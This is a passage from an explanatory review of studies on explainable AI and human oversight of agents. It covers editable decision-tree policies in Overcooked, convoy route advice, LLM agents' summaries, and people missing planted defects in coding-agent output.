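A person who sees a bad rule in Minecraft can only work around it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people change the rules in Overcooked, a game in which a person and an agent cook and deliver soups together. In one demonstration with an agent from earlier research, a player put an ingredient on the counter for the agent to pick up. The agent had not learned this strategy and stood still for about 80% of the remaining time.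 A player who could edit the agent's policy might have fixed this.

The researchers trained tree policies with a method that, like SYMPOL, keeps the tests hard during training. When paired with the simulated partners used in training, the trees performed worse than neural networks. In a kitchen where a barrier forces the two cooks to pass items to each other, the tree earned an average reward of 315 and the network 403. In a kitchen where they can also work separately, the tree earned 171 and the network 295. A simple hand-written strategy of sharing ingredients earned 408 in the second kitchen, so even the network was far from the best possible result there.

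Fifty people then played four rounds in each kitchen, with ten people in each of these groups:

| Group | Agent | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person can change the tree |
| Retraining | Tree | The agent trains on the person's play, and the person sees the new tree |
| Viewing | Fixed tree | The person sees the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same fixed tree | No explanation |
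| Network | Fixed neural network | No explanation |

Comparing visible and hidden trees isolates the effect of the explanation, because the agent is the same in both cases. Seeing the tree had no clear benefit. This may be because the trees were so simple, with two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, that people could learn much of the policy by playing. The leaves also contained probabilities for several actions, so even someone who had memorized the tree could not always predict the next action.

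Editing was more useful. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than people with a fixed tree, whether or not those people could see it. The editing and retraining groups also improved over the four rounds. The network group's lead over the editing group was not significant there. In the kitchen with the barrier, the network group did better than all four tree groups, and no group clearly improved with practice. But several people who edited their trees beat the network group's best score in the third or fourth round.

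The network started with a better policy, so its lead shows that performance can drop when training cannot make a readable policy as good. It does not show that people work better without explanations. Editing recovered some of the lost performance. In the kitchen with optional cooperation, people familiar with decision trees improved more, and opinions of the editing interface varied widely.

The editing group's advantage over the viewing group also fits the earlier point that oversight requires control as well as understanding. A player who sees that the agent never picks up tomatoes can fetch them instead, but needs to be able to edit the tree to make the agent do it.

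### Telling people the agent's current task

The agents in both games used policies simple enough to display as trees. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) instead used a learned Overcooked agent with two layers, in which a manager chooses one of twelve subtasks and worker policies carry it out. The system turns the manager's choice into a statement such as "I want to put onion in pot". This names the subtask the manager actually chose, but not the conditions under which the agent would choose it.

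Of the 38 participants, 14 got no explanations, 14 read the statements as text and 10 heard them. Average scores were 125 without explanations and 114 with them, but the difference was not significant. Text and audio gave similar scores. People who heard the statements improved by 11.2 points per session, compared with 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who got no explanations, but these differences could also be due to chance.

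The study was too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. The observed difference between having explanations and not having them was 0.51 standard deviations, which would require about 60 people in each group. Fernandes and Sardinha had 24 and 14. They had planned for a larger effect and acknowledge that the study lacked the power to detect a moderate one.

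Some of the problems they report don't depend on sample size. Several people in the text group did not notice the statements until later sessions. The manager also sometimes switched subtasks before the worker had finished, so an explanation that was faithful when it appeared can be out of date a second later, when the agent does something other than what it announced.

### Do reasons make people reject wrong advice?

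Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, counted how many of an agent's errors people caught, which none of the experiments in Minecraft or Overcooked did. Their study at the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether giving the agent's reasons reduces complacency, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, which they had to accept or reject. Over three missions it made 18 suggestions, 6 of them wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats, read messages from their commander and answered questions that tested their situation awareness.

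In the first experiment, 20 people received only the agent's suggestion. Another 20 also received a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third group of 20 received the suggestion, the reason and how many hours ago the agent had got the information. A second experiment used the same three levels of explanation with 60 new people, but the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons were longer and covered both routes.

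| Average result | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: right advice rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| First experiment: trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Second experiment: wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: right advice rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
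| Second experiment: trust, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, people who were given short reasons caught 81% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 46% for people who weren't. The reasons probably helped because they named something people could check. If the reason was to avoid a bomb, for example, they could look for a message from the commander that the area was now clear.

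Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit, and people caught only 56% of the errors. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. A four-hour-old report might still be correct, and the agent did not indicate how certain it was. People seem to have deferred to the agent as a result.

The group that saw the age of the report nevertheless did best on questions about perceiving their surroundings. The researchers suspect that this group paid more attention to its surroundings and less to the route decisions. Scores for predicting the convoy's future situation also tended to rise with the amount of information. Good situation awareness therefore does not guarantee that a person will notice the agent's errors. Overall workload scores did not differ clearly among the groups.

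In the second experiment, reasons had no significant effect on any of the outcomes in the table. Even people who were given no reasons caught 83% of the wrong suggestions, which left less room for improvement. But they also rejected 31% of the right suggestions and averaged 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 7% and 14.1 in the first experiment. The extra information on the map may have made people more critical without improving their judgment. However, the two experiments had different participants, and the agent's messages also changed.

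RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time. Wright and colleagues cite earlier findings that consistently reliable systems encourage complacency. Supervisors may therefore do worse than these results suggest with an agent that makes one mistake in a hundred decisions.

### Decision trees against other explanations

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people recruited online. Each person answered 14 questions about imaginary people's preferences or behaviour. A virtual agent gave them advice, which was wrong 5 times. One group saw a decision tree with three tests. Other groups saw explanations such as similar past cases, the probability of each answer or a counterfactual.

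The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, trust or how often people accepted wrong advice. It did affect how well people thought the agent explained itself. On a questionnaire with a maximum of 210 points, counterfactuals scored 177, trees 164, no explanation 158 and probabilities 145. Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation.

This evidence shows how people react to trees, not how well a tree-fitting method works. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and none described an actual policy. When the advice was wrong, they wrote an explanation that supported it, so a reader could spot the error only by knowing something that contradicted it.

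This may explain why Wright and colleagues found a benefit from reasons and Silva and colleagues did not. People could check the agent's reason against independent information from the convoy's commander. For the delivery robot, "I moved because no person is near" is useful to a nurse who can see the corridor, but a supervisor who sees only the robot's sensor readings cannot tell if the sensors missed a child.

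### Planted and natural errors by language-model agents

The supply agent from earlier has no complete rule list to show its supervisor, only its log, a summary or its own reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check such information from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

In their first study, 12 people gave the agent several tasks and could follow every step. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the full log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

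The second study had 12 participants and compared three types of summary of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the main steps, a text used citations to link its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% |
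| Specification | 65% | 100% |

The specification did best, but each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The first column is also based on only 23 judgements per summary. It may be more useful to know that people who missed errors often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart clearly shows that the agent visited the right website, but a reader can easily miss that it misread a price there.

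A flowchart of this kind resembles a route through a decision tree, but it doesn't contain a rule for what the agent would do in another situation. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand and deliberately followed the agent's log, so the specification showed a tick beside any requirement logged as complete, even when it wasn't. A checklist can therefore repeat the agent's mistake and make it more convincing.

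The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with another 12 people. It helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but made no meaningful difference to accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, by 0.85 standard deviations.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent, and planted errors in the agent's code for four of the tasks. In two of these, the error made an automatic check fail. In the other two, it was a silent defect, meaning the code passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The code for the remaining two tasks was correct. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

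Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who had used AI agents more often did no better than those who had used them less.

In the experiment, people had the requirements and the complete code, could run their own tests and could question the agent, yet most silent defects remained. That leaves much room for improvement, but the experiment did not compare explanations, so we cannot tell whether a rule or tree would have helped. The time people spent was a better sign of success than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

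### Why trust can rise without better detection

Researchers often report trust without measuring whether people catch errors. The table shows which outcomes the studies covered, with self-reported confidence counted under trust.

| Study | Situation awareness | Team performance | Workload | Trust | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
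| Paleja and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wright and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Silva and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An explanation can change people's opinion of an agent even when the agent's behavior stays the same. In the Minecraft building experiment, the researchers told participants that they would play with three different agents, but all three used the same program. People rated the agent as more intelligent when they saw its trees than when they saw no explanation. Those who saw only the tree for the agent's actions also trusted it more. However, the trees did not make novices faster, and explanations slowed experts down.

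To catch errors, a supervisor has to treat right and wrong decisions differently. General trust makes people more likely to accept both. Suppose the agent is right in a share p of cases, and the supervisor accepts a share a of its right decisions and a share b of its wrong ones. The share of cases that the supervisor judges correctly is

$$pa+(1-p)(1-b).$$

If an explanation raises both a and b by x, this share changes by (2p − 1)x. It therefore rises whenever the agent is right more than half the time, even though the supervisor catches fewer errors.

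For example, suppose the supply agent places 100 orders, 90 of them right. A supervisor accepts 80% of the right orders and 40% of the wrong ones, judging 72 + 6 = 78 orders correctly. A reassuring explanation then raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points. The supervisor now judges 81 + 5 = 86 orders correctly, but accepts five wrong orders instead of four. A study that reported only trust and overall accuracy would count this explanation as a success, even though one of those wrong orders could be for the wrong drug.

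Lower trust can be a good sign, because some distrust is appropriate when an agent is often wrong. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, the agent was wrong a third of the time, and the group that caught the most errors also gave the lowest trust ratings. Its ratings were significantly lower than in the group that saw the age of the report, but not clearly lower than in the group without reasons.

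Trust also depends on things other than the explanation. In the Overcooked kitchen with optional cooperation, people trusted the neural network more than the hidden tree. Both were black boxes to them, but the network played better. Silva and colleagues found that people who thought the agent explained itself well also tended to trust it, with a correlation of 0.56, but neither the type of explanation nor people's rating of it affected how often they accepted the agent's advice. A questionnaire about trust may therefore not predict whether people follow the agent.

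### Every step, on demand or at exceptions

When the agent explains every step, the supervisor doesn't need to know when to ask. But this also draws attention away from the agent and its surroundings, as the Minecraft experts' slower times suggest. Fernandes and Sardinha first tried a continuous display and found in pilot tests that it overwhelmed people. Their final system made a statement only when the person blocked the agent's path, when the agent began an essential subtask or switched subtasks, or when the agent had travelled a certain distance. The system waited at least six seconds between statements.

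People can read an explanation more easily when the task stops. In the convoy experiments, the simulation paused until the participant decided on the route, and in Paleja and colleagues' experiment, people viewed the trees between rounds. A nurse could similarly study the delivery robot's rules before a shift, but during the shift the robot will keep moving while the nurse reads.

Showing explanations only on request avoids the constant distraction, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study wanted a short overview with details they could open. But people have to suspect a problem before they look for one. In their first study, many participants checked further only when something in the answer looked wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were usually confident when they missed a defect, so they would have had little reason to request an explanation.

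A warning can prompt people to look for defects, but the effect may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a single warning at the start of a shift is unlikely to keep a supervisor alert until the end.

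These experiments did not compare the three schedules. Explaining only exceptions seems a sensible compromise, provided somebody chooses the exceptions well. The agent's assumptions are good candidates for explanation. Participants who checked Magentic-UI's answers praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. The supply agent could likewise point out that nobody specified a glove size and that it chose medium.

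However, an agent can announce only the exceptions it detects. If the delivery robot gives a reason only when it stops for a person, the display will be blank for most of the day, including any time the sensors miss a child and the robot keeps moving.
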